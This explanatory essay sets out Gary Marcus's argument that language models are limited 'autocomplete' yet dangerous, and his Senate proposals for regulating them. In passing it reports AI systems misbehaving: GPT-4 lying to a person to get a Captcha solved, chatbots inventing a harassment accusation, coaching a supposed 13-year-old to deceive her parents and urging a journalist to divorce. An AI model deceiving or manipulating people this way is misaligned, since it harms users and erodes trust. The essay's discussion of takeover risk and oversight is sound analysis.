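# Gary Marcus on why language models are both limited and dangerous

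## What does Marcus mean when he calls language models autocomplete?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a long-standing critic of neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs behind most current AI. He has written about them since a 1992 monograph on how children acquire language, and he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to be useful. Since 2022 Marcus has argued that LLMs imitate writing without understanding the world, and that they are dangerous enough to need strict regulation.

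The first of these views is often summed up by the word "autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. The autocomplete claim is that a language model continues text by statistical imitation and does not reason from an understanding of the world.

### How a model arrives at a false sentence

LLMs work in tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

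p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Suppose, with invented numbers and only four candidates, that a model at a temperature of 1 continues the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with probabilities of 60% for "Canberra", 30% for "Sydney", 7% for "Melbourne" and 3% for "a". The right answer is the most likely, but the model will still print "Sydney" about three times in ten. "Sydney" is then part of the text the model has to continue, so the likely next tokens are ones that suit a sentence about Sydney as a capital, and the model may go on to place the federal parliament there. The resulting statement is grammatical and confidently worded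 but false, and is usually called a hallucination.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which takes "Sydney" down to about 20%. Near zero, the software always picks the most likely token. That removes the randomness, but on some other question the most likely answer may be false. The first phase of training pushes the network to give high probability to whatever token came next in its training text, and people write false things, or write about Sydney far more often than about Canberra.

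In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus reports that ChatGPT described his friend Harry Shearer, the actor and comedian, as British. Shearer is a native of Los Angeles, as the first page of his Wikipedia entry says, and ChatGPT had presumably processed that page along with thousands of others about him. Marcus argues that the model has no stable record of Shearer. Instead, it reconstructs him each time from scattered bits of information, and small details of the context determine whether it describes him as British or American.

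### The king of pastiche

Marcus had worked out the mechanism he has in mind two and a half years earlier. In December 2022, when examples of ChatGPT's blunders were circulating widely, a reader asked how GPT, OpenAI's family of models, could be so brilliant and so stupid at once. Marcus answered in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute* that GPT-3 is "the king of pastiche", a mimic that recombines what people have written without understanding how the world works.

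He then explains why the mimicry goes wrong. Much of knowledge consists of links between particular things and particular properties, which cognitive scientists call bindings. He argues that GPT sometimes loses these bindings during training, and he connects the loss to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent tokens. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, which makes the network very good at replacing a phrase with a synonym. But the similarity can also lead it to replace a thing with something merely related, as in the invented example above, where one well-known Australian city replaces another.

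His other complaint is that GPT never fully masters abstract relations, such as the rule that for any two countries A and B, if A won more games than B, then A is the better candidate for the country that won the most. A person who grasps this rule can apply it to countries nobody has mentioned before. Marcus had made this argument at length in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, drawing on an earlier experiment that he described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. In 1998 he trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, where the correct output is the same as the input, using only even numbers in binary. The networks gave correct outputs for some even numbers that were not in the training data but failed systematically on odd ones.

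In binary, every even number ends in 0, so a network trained only on even numbers can learn that the last digit of the answer is always 0. Given 0111 (seven), it returns 0110 (six). A person would have seen that the task was to copy the number. Marcus drew from this a distinction between interpolating within the range of the training data, which networks do well, and extrapolating beyond it, which they do badly. He told Hoffmann that LLMs are extremely good at approximating the function of how humans use language, but that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." He said much the same to the physicist Brian Greene in a World Science Festival conversation. It is fair to ask how far a result from networks with a single hidden layer applies to systems many orders of magnitude larger. Marcus thinks it does apply, and cites a later paper by six Apple researchers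 that, in his reading, shows the same breakdown far from the training data.

The 2022 essay's main example is a piece of GPT text, passed on by a reader, that recommends churros, which are sticks of fried dough, for surgery. According to the text, their compact size "allows for greater precision and control during surgery". Marcus argues that GPT took something people had written about one small object and applied it to another, rather than finding a web page about churros and surgery or reasoning from first principles. In his account, the people who wrote the training text were mostly talking about real things, and somebody had said something similar about a small surgical tool, of which it was true. The network groups churros loosely with other small objects, "presumably" including baseballs, grasshoppers and forceps, and so it can describe churros in words that fit forceps. The sentence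 sounds sensible because each part of it came from something a person meant. Some small objects do allow greater precision in surgery, but on this account GPT cannot distinguish them from those that don't.

This is a conjecture. Marcus does not measure where churros lie in GPT's embeddings, and one sentence is not enough to tell whether GPT was ignorant about churros or complying with a request, since a comic writer who knows exactly what a churro is could write the same line if asked. "Cut and paste" is also a loose description of how the network works, because it stores numerical weights, not a library of sentences to cut from.

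Marcus is less dismissive of GPT than the phrase "mere autocomplete" suggests. He wrote the essay partly to dispute the idea that GPT succeeds by luck, like monkeys at typewriters, and he attributes a similar view to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. He accepts that chance plays a part, but monkeys would need billions of years to produce the churro passage, whereas GPT regularly produces fluent and often plausible prose with nobody filtering it. His account of clusters and substitutions is meant to explain both why the output is so good and why it fails. He agrees with Bender that GPT does not know how the world works. In the 2025 essay he goes further in crediting LLMs, calling it "actually astonishing" that they get as far as they do without explicit models of the world.

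When the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Marcus for his podcast around the turn of 2023, he objected that he was a king of pastiche too. If someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, his answer would also be a blend of things he had read, in his own words. In the transcript excerpts in Bownds (2023), *A skeptical take on the AI revolution*, Marcus grants that people sometimes just mimic. But he says they often have an internal model of something outside themselves, and his autocomplete claim depends on language models lacking one. He said he was building such a model of Klein as they spoke, and constantly updating it, while the "pastiche machine" was only putting together pieces of text.

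### His words and other people's

Marcus was calling language models autocomplete by June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had become convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Marcus replied in *Nonsense on Stilts* that LaMDA does not try to connect to the world at all: "it just tries to be the best version of autocomplete it can be". On his account, it only predicts which words suit a context. He compared such systems to foreign-language Scrabble players who score points with English words without knowing what they mean. Turn-by-turn navigation software, by contrast, connects its symbols to the world "just fine", he noted.

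Fortune (2022) dates his post announcing the essay to June 12 and paraphrases his view as being that all LLMs do is predict a pattern in language. He spoke to CNN the next day. According to Metz, in *No, Google’s AI is not sentient*, he said the best way to think of such systems was as a "glorified version" of the software that predicts the next word in a text message. Only the words "glorified version" are certainly his. The example that follows, in which "I'm really hungry so I want to go to a" leads to "restaurant", may be Metz's own. She does quote one full sentence from him: "Nobody should think auto-complete, even on steroids, is conscious."

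The December 2022 essay uses the phrase "a glorified version of cut and paste" instead of "autocomplete", and adds that everything is paraphrased before it is pasted. Marcus returned to "autocomplete" in the Klein interview, where he said that reliability and truthfulness do not improve as networks grow, because the systems lack models of the world: "They're just looking, basically, at autocomplete."

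"Auto-complete on steroids" reached a wider public in May 2025 through a report by the news agency AFP, which The Jakarta Post ran as *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025). Marcus used the phrase to concede that LLMs have uses. He called them "very useful for auto-complete on steroids", and gave coding and brainstorming as examples. He was describing a use in which occasional errors do little harm, rather than offering a theory of how the model works internally. His theory has stayed the same while his slogans have changed. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), which covers his appearance at a summit in December 2025, paraphrases him as again noting that LLMs lack world models.

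### What the training goal leaves open

Marcus combines two claims when he calls language models "autocomplete". The first is that companies train these systems to predict text, and nobody disputes that training begins this way. The second is that the trained network contains statistics of wording and no model of the world. The main objection to Marcus is that the second claim does not follow from the first.

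A network trained to predict text may have to predict what comes after "347 + 285 =". It could memorize sums, but there are far too many of them, and a network that had learned a procedure for adding would predict better. Training favors whatever lowers the prediction error, whether that is a table of common phrases or something closer to arithmetic. The same goes for text about chess games, family trees or capitals. The only way to find out which kind of solution a given network has learned is to test it or look inside.

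Language models are also no longer trained only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model produce complete answers, score them by human ratings or an automatic check such as whether a program runs, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After enough of this, the probabilities no longer approximate how people use words. In the Australian example, they shift toward "Canberra" because graders reward it, however often the training text mentions Sydney. The model still produces one token at a time, so "autocomplete" describes how it generates text but no longer describes the goal of its training. In an excerpt from *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus (2024) acknowledges that systems like GPT-4 rely heavily on human feedback, though he is discussing the low pay of the people who provide it. In the same passage he calls generative AI "a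 black box that nobody fully understands", a description that fits poorly with firm statements about what these systems lack.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers. They trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the model's computation. This network breaks the model's activity into "features", each of which responds to a recognizable theme, so researchers can trace which features influence others. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to favor "Austin". To check that the middle step mattered, the researchers replaced the Texas features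 with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

If the model had only been combining phrases in which Dallas and Austin appear near each other, swapping one state for another halfway through should not have produced the new state's capital. The network was using something like a binding between Dallas and Texas, and something like a general relation between states and capitals, both of which Marcus had found lacking in GPT-3. But this is one simple geography example in one model, and the team reported that its method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

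Marcus replies most fully to this kind of evidence in the June 2025 essay, where he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some slice of the world. A video game has one in the data that record where each character stands. An ant has one, since it tracks its position as it wanders and can head straight home. Marcus writes that nobody can point to a place in an LLM where everything about a given person is stored, or to a procedure for updating it. He says interpretability research has had "very limited success" in finding such models. The one solid result he accepts is a January 2023 report that a network trained on records of the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board.

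Marcus uses chess as his test case. A model can play the opening from statistics alone, because the same few sequences appear on thousands of web pages. But by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, almost none of which the model has memorized, and LLMs begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but in a game a reader sent him, it tried to make that move. Reinforcement learning had not fixed the problem by the time the computer scientist Mathieu Acher played against o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It twice made an illegal move, after four moves in one case and six in the other.

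The Dallas experiment does not meet Marcus's standard, because it shows an intermediate step within a single calculation, not a representation that persists and is updated as events unfold. It does count against his stronger claims, such as "everything that they do is through mimicry". Much of the remaining dispute is over how explicit and reliable a representation must be to count as a world model, and Marcus concedes in a footnote that perhaps any sort of model would qualify under a broad enough definition. His argument about robustness is stronger, because a player who loses track of the board after six moves does not have a usable model of it, even if a probe finds some representation of the board inside.

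Marcus has since given up some of this view. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted record results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments. That day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the system "explicitly creates" symbolic world models and manipulates them. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade and called this extraordinarily vindicating, and he said the key question was how robust the ability is. The evidence came from Astra's working notes, which had been published by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test. In them, the model recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms, and matched operations to controls. Such notes reveal little about the network's internals, and Marcus complained that outsiders still know too little about how the system works.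 But they do show a model keeping an explicit, updatable record of its surroundings in the text it generates one token at a time.

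## How can a system with such limits be dangerous?

Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the damage a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on the power people give it. He published it in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, and Marcus had shared the remark approvingly on Twitter. Some readers who knew him as a skeptic wondered whether he had changed his mind. He replied that he hadn't, and that he still saw LLMs as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

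### Mediocre AI with access

Marcus argues that a machine would not have to be superintelligent to do serious damage, since plenty of people who were no geniuses have done so. He concludes that power matters most, and that it often comes down to access. For example, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could, in principle, destroy the world.

He then pointed to two changes in how LLMs were used. They had done little harm as a laboratory curiosity, but now huge numbers of people were using them and criminals had taken an interest. Companies were also connecting them to the outside world. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any piece of software, even though the models made things up and nobody could fully control them. Marcus called the risk from unreliable AI that is widely used and has access to the world "MAI risk", for mediocre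 AI. He distinguished this from Hinton's worry about machines that rapidly improve themselves, which he did not see as an immediate possibility. When an interviewer asked him that May why AI had suddenly become so formidable, he said he still thought LLMs were pretty dumb, but that people were giving them a lot of power.

The nuclear codes example shows that access can make up for a shortage of intelligence, but not for a complete lack of it, since a toddler with the same codes could not launch anything. So it still matters how competent LLMs are, and one of Marcus's own examples suggests that they were already fairly competent. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 tricked a human into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and to do this it had to tell a lie that the person was likely to believe.

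The name "mediocre AI" also fits only some of his examples. Marcus defines the risk by unreliability, yet much of the essay is about misuse, or deliberate harm. He quotes a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that LLMs would let criminals write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in much greater numbers, and imitate a particular person's writing style. Marcus goes further and suggests that terrorism and mass propaganda together could lead to nuclear war, or to the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. None of this requires an unreliable model, and a fraudster would prefer a reliable one.

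### What each harm depends on

The many harms Marcus has named since 2023 depend on different properties of the technology. If LLMs did reason from an understanding of the world, contrary to his autocomplete claim, only some of these harms would shrink.

| Harm | What it mainly depends on | If the autocomplete claim were false |
|---|---|---|
| False medical information | Unreliability | Smaller, if understanding reduced errors |
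| Mass disinformation and fraud | Fluency and low cost | Still there, perhaps larger |
| Damage by AI agents connected to other software | Access | Fewer blunders, but probably more access |
| Loss of control over self-improving machines | Competence | More likely |

Marcus gave the medical example in an interview, CTech's *Gary Marcus* (2023), where he predicted that fake articles would flood science and that people would take the wrong medicine or even die because of the misinformation. A model with a sound grasp of medicine would presumably produce fewer falsehoods by mistake. But doctors understand the world and still sometimes prescribe the wrong drug, and a system with no world model could be right nearly all the time about common illnesses because its training text covers them so thoroughly. The error rate is what matters to a patient, and researchers can measure it without settling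 the dispute about world models.

A propagandist needs only fluent text and does not mind if it is false. In June 2023 Marcus told AFP that whoever was better at spreading disinformation would win elections. The longer version of the story, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, connects this with fake photographs that were getting cheaper and more convincing. Image generators make such pictures, so the autocomplete claim hardly applies to them. Marcus also warned that politicians would dismiss true reports as AI fakes, which they can do once the public knows that good fakes exist. If language models turned out to understand their readers, their propaganda would probably become more persuasive.

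An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Marcus's example in the CTech interview was AutoGPT, in which one bot has another bot write code even though, he said, it does not understand things like security. He expected a lot of security holes. A better model would leave fewer holes, but its owners would probably also let it do more with less supervision, so a mistake could do more damage.

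Runaway self-improvement is different, because Marcus's low opinion of LLMs is a reason to worry less about it. A machine cannot redesign itself into something beyond human control unless it is very good at engineering, and a pure imitator of text would not be. If he is wrong about the limits of LLMs, this is the danger he has underestimated. Most of his case for regulation would still hold, and the greater risk of runaway self-improvement would strengthen it.

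### Error rates and total errors

Even harm that comes from unreliability may grow while models improve, because use can grow faster than accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers that do not come from Marcus, that people ask a model 100 million questions a day and it gets 4% of them wrong. That makes 4 million wrong answers. Later the error rate has halved to 2%, but people now ask a billion questions a day, so there are 20 million wrong answers:

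new total / old total = (1/2) × 10 = 5

Total errors have grown fivefold, even though each answer is half as likely to be wrong. The error rate would have had to fall tenfold, to 0.4%, to keep the total at 4 million.

This calculation counts the wrong release date for a film the same as the wrong dose of a drug. If 1% of the errors were serious at first and only 0.1% later, serious errors would fall from 40,000 a day to 20,000 while the total rose. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone notices a mistake before acting on it, and people may check less as they come to trust the model. Nor does it include the benefits. Right answers go from 96 million a day to 980 million, and some of the people who got a wrong answer would have found an equally wrong one elsewhere. So neither a growing number of errors nor a falling error rate is enough to show whether the harm is shrinking or whether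 it outweighs the good.

### His view of extinction

Marcus has generally worried much less about extinction than about these harms. The tweet about Hinton included a figure of 1%, which Marcus called "just a thought experiment" in the essay that followed. He wrote that nobody had any idea how likely such disasters were, but that the probability was not zero.

In June 2023 Marcus told AFP that the existential threat from AI might be "overblown" (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*). He was not very concerned about extinction for the time being, because the scenarios were not concrete enough. A week earlier, leading AI researchers and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus did not sign it, and he asked why anyone who believed in such a risk would work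 on the technology. His own worst case was that someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict might escalate to nuclear war.

He still held this opinion in May 2025, when he argued about "doom" with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Marcus thought a catastrophe likely but extinction vanishingly unlikely, since humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a disaster of this kind. He raised it because his view of Elon Musk had changed, not because he thought LLMs had become smarter. Musk's company xAI had just released the chatbot Grok 4, and Musk had said at the launch that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it.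 He also hoped to build billions of robots, and his company could not stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse. Marcus's list of what it would take to "really screw up the planet" includes an impulsive person with worldwide influence and an AI that is "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)", which takes his 2023 argument about power to an extreme. He added that the chance of Musk getting a billion robots out by 2030 was close to zero.

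Marcus inferred from the Grok episode that xAI's main method of alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) was trial and error. He did not see how training data alone could make a system safe unless the system could represent moral principles and reason about them. Axios quotes him as saying of LLMs in general, at the December 2025 summit, that "you can't really align them", because they hallucinate and may do harm even when told not to.

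Marcus's view that language models are limited is most closely connected here to his view that they are dangerous. If a system does not understand what harm is, nobody can count on it to obey an instruction to avoid harm. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Marcus had written in July that most other major LLMs did not share Grok's antisocial tendencies, at least without deliberate efforts to bring them out. Some developers had evidently aligned their models better than others. The defensible claim is that nobody can guarantee how an LLM will behave.

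The question came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction. He did not believe that machines were trying to take over, or that they were superintelligent yet, though he presumed they would become superintelligent eventually. He argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to kill every last human, and said he had never seen anyone predicting extinction address this in a sophisticated way. He also complained that each new warning of doom brings the AI companies more investment and therefore more power. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With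 Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon but gives a plausible and disconcerting account of the thinking inside two leading labs.

Three percent is low for the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Musk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction. None of these figures is a measurement, and Hinton says that anybody who gives one is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

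### Shouldn't smarter models be safer?

The same week Marcus published his essay on mediocre AI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling up AI models. Marcus signed it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, did not. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson wrote that extreme caution about AI seemed far from absurd to him, but that he was confused by signatories who had been ridiculing GPT until about a week before. If they thought GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he asked, wouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer, so that the world should scale up AI as fast as it can? And if they thought GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too smart, why couldn't they say so? He had no such complaint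 about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down AI scaling altogether and was terrified of GPT-4 because he found it so impressive.

Marcus might reply, as he told Klein, that bigger models do not become more truthful. But if scaling adds so little, stopping it prevents little. In its strongest form, the objection is that larger models either correct the errors Marcus fears or differ too little from existing ones to be worth stopping.

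The dilemma wrongly assumes that danger depends on intelligence alone. A model that writes better phishing messages is smarter and also more dangerous, but a model can also gain abilities much faster than reliability. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts language-model agents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo spent more than a decade on its cars before opening the service to the public, and began in suburban Phoenix, where the roads form a grid and the weather is predictable. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. AI companies have instead released agents whose abilities far exceed their reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. He is more worried about what happens as people close it, because most ways of making AI reliable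 involve rebuilding human work around AI.

Part of Aaronson's objection still holds. When harm comes from plain mistakes, such as bad medical advice, a better model is safer for each user, and a pause in training would keep the worse one in use longer. The argument from access is a good reason to limit deployment (making a system available to users) but a much weaker reason to stop training. Marcus seems to have agreed. He said in May 2023 that he would rather pause deployment, and that he had signed the letter mostly to stand with other critics of AI.

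Casey Newton made a different complaint in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer in December 2024. He divided critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put Marcus in the first camp, though he admitted that Marcus did not say quite that. Newton pointed out that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Marcus had used to show the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought skeptics were focusing on what AI did badly while engineers were extending what it could do, and that people who expect AI to collapse will not prepare for the possibility that it works.

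Newton also supplied some evidence that smarter systems are not necessarily safer. He thought chatbots were much more honest and helpful than they had been two years earlier, but said they were also causing more harm. His example came from Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who said the hacking attempts the company saw had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. These figures count attempts, not successful break-ins, and do not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

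Marcus replied within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, agreeing that the world should prepare for more dangerous AI. He would bet a lot that LLMs were reaching diminishing returns, with extra data and computing power bringing smaller gains, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately, because a global treaty tends to take about a decade.

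This is the logic of insurance. If preparing costs C, and would avert a loss L in the event that scaling works, then at a probability of 5% it is worthwhile when

0.05 × L > C

or in other words when the loss is more than twenty times the cost. That is a good answer to Newton's practical complaint. Marcus can expect scaling to fail and still want a treaty in case it succeeds, just as a homeowner who expects no fire buys fire insurance.

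The 5% figure is the chance that models become very capable, so it does not answer Aaronson's question of why incapable ones are dangerous. In the same reply, Marcus separately argues that an AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and that one that hallucinates could end up choosing targets for weapons. He thought the second danger was close because OpenAI had just announced that it would work with the defense company Anduril.

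Aaronson had also asked whether the signatories' reasoning would have stopped the printing press, and the insurance argument does not settle that either. Whether a 5% risk justifies a measure depends on the measure's downsides, which Marcus does not estimate. Negotiating a treaty has few, but a long halt to a useful technology would have serious ones. In his reply to Newton, Marcus also does not say what kind of progress would make him less worried, given that he fears LLMs if they stay unreliable and wants to be ready in case they become reliable.

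## What did he tell the Senate, and what rules does he want?

On May 16, 2023, Marcus testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech in his voice that he had never given. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his real speeches had produced the voice.

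Marcus had turned to policy only three months before. He told the senators he did so because of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had advised a journalist to get a divorce. He had expected chatbots to make things up, but he had also expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney for a while, since two earlier systems, Tay and Galactica, had been withdrawn after similar trouble. Microsoft kept it running. He remembered thinking, "This is frightening," and he stopped writing much about the technical side of AI.

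### The examples he gave

Marcus compared current AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. An open-source language model "seems to have played a role" in a person's suicide. It asked why the person had not acted sooner and never suggested getting help from a human. A third system, available to millions of children, told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He also brought up Auto-GPT, which he had criticized for its likely security holes, because it could write code and had direct access to the internet.

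Another example was a fake news story written by GPT-4, in which leaked documents suggested that extraterrestrials were secretly manipulating the US Senate. CMSWire's *OpenAI CEO Testifies on AI Safety and Ethics at US Senate Hearing* reports that he opened his testimony with it. The official transcript of his spoken statement does not contain the story, so it probably comes from the written statement he submitted.

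These single cases show what chatbots can do, but not how often they do it. Marcus was careful to say "seems" in the suicide case, since a conversation before a death may not have caused it. He predicted harm from Auto-GPT but did not report that any had occurred.

### Weak reasoning, threatened democracy

Under oath, Marcus was as dismissive of the technology as he had been in his essays. When Blumenthal asked about jobs, he said that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it was unreliable, could not really plan and had limited ability to reason. He said AGI was not close, "despite all of the media hype". He supposed for the sake of argument that it would take 50 years, though moments earlier he had said that nobody knew whether AI would start to reduce the total number of jobs in 10 years or in 100.

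Yet he had also told the senators that "democracy itself is threatened", and the threats he described don't require a machine that can plan. He said outsiders would use the new systems to sway elections with persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, and insiders would use them to manipulate markets. Chatbots would also shape their users' opinions without anyone noticing, in ways that depended on the data a company had chosen to train them on. He cited an experiment in which people's views changed after they worked with an opinionated language model.

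In one answer, Marcus traced a danger directly to a limitation. Senator Mazie Hirono had asked Altman what counts as a harmful request, and Marcus said she had identified the central scientific problem, which is that nobody can yet make a machine understand everything the word "harm" covers. Instead, developers collect examples, label them, and have the system check whether a new request resembles them. A harmful request that resembles none of them may get through.

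### Three rules for Senator Kennedy

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English, as if they were "queen or king for a day", and Marcus named three.

1. A safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a company may sell a new drug.
2. A "nimble" agency to monitor systems both before and after release, with the authority to recall them.
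3. Public money for research on AI that can reason about what it is doing, because he thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly.

Kennedy said the first was a good one, though he wasn't sure he agreed with it. Marcus replied, "You didn't ask for three that you would agree with."

The review would center on a safety case, a documented argument that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. Outside experts would check it before the company got a license. For something like Auto-GPT, they would want to know how the developer had dealt with the cybersecurity risks. Marcus thought the United States probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization because there were so many risks and so much information to keep up with. He also wanted an international agency. Without one, he argued, companies might have to train a separate model for each of 190 countries, which would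 be very expensive and do a lot of harm to the climate. He admitted that he was not the person to work out the diplomacy.

He gave more detail in his written answers to the senators, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), dated June 13. Small research deployments would need little more than registration, while examiners of large ones could demand more data or further safeguards. Auditors would keep checking systems for bias and medical misinformation after release. Companies would have to disclose far more about how their systems work and what they trained them on. He asked for licensing and watermarking (putting a detectable mark in a system's output) for all deployed generative AI, so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. He also asked for a law that would make companies responsible even for indirect harms, such as a criminal's use of their tools to run armies of bots. He wanted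 AI companies to train on copyrighted work only if the owner had opted in. After a period of perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to such work.

Watermarking is probably the weakest item on the list. A propagandist who runs an open-source model on his own computer can often remove the watermarking code, so the rule would mostly bind companies and users who are not trying to hide anything.

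### What should trigger the rules?

All three witnesses wanted regulation, but they disagreed about when it should begin. Marcus would look first at how many people a product reaches. His standard example was a product that reaches 100 million people with no outside review, and he said that releasing something to a million people, or even 10 million, was different.

Altman proposed licenses for models above a capability threshold. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to change a person's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He said a limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to define but less accurate. He told Hirono he wanted licensing because of where the technology was heading, not because of what models could do in 2023. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", which puts the strictest rules on the riskiest uses, such as elections, rather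 than regulating the underlying technology. Hirono was doubtful because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud.

A trigger based on scale works however intelligent the models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives one user in a million some advice that leads to a serious injury. If r is the risk per user and N the number of users, the expected number of injuries is r × N, and the chance of at least one is

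1 − (1 − r)^N

A company that tries the chatbot on 10,000 people has a 1% chance of seeing an injury. With a million users the chance is about 63%, and with 100 million users there will be about 100 injuries. Neither formula includes how the chatbot arrives at its advice, so a machine with a perfect model of the world and a pure mimic would do the same damage if they had the same injury rate r. A regulator can therefore count users without deciding whether Marcus is right about language models. Using Altman's capability thresholds would require the regulator to judge what a model can do, which is what Marcus and the industry disagree about.

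The same numbers are why he wanted an agency that could recall products as well as review them before release. A trial with 10,000 people would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million harm, just as drug trials miss rare side effects. Releasing the chatbot to a million people first would give the agency a fair chance of catching the problem while it had few victims. Marcus made this point with a proverb about closing the barn door before the horses leave.

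Counting users is much less helpful when a few people can do enormous damage. One laboratory with a model that designs pathogens could do more harm than any popular chatbot, and Altman's threshold would cover that model despite its small number of users. Auto-GPT had far fewer than 100 million users, and Marcus still wanted an outside agency to review it. When Blumenthal asked which areas needed especially strict rules, Marcus listed medical and psychiatric advice, and systems that can act on the internet, for instance by ordering chemicals. In practice, he wanted to regulate by scale, use and access, and the 100 million figure was an example of regulating by scale.

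### Capture, lawsuits and the pause letter

Marcus himself raised one of the main objections to his plan. Asked about the dangers of a new agency, he named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. The rules might do nothing about the risks but be so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought this usually happened to American agencies, and Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver a regulator without enough scientific expertise.

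Part of Marcus's answer was to give independent scientists access to systems before release. Light rules for small deployments would also help newcomers. But neither measure would protect his proposed agency from the government it belongs to, because the president can fire the head of a Cabinet-level department. If Congress had created the agency in 2023, by September 2026 it would have been under a White House that Marcus complained seemed "too close with OpenAI to take serious action".

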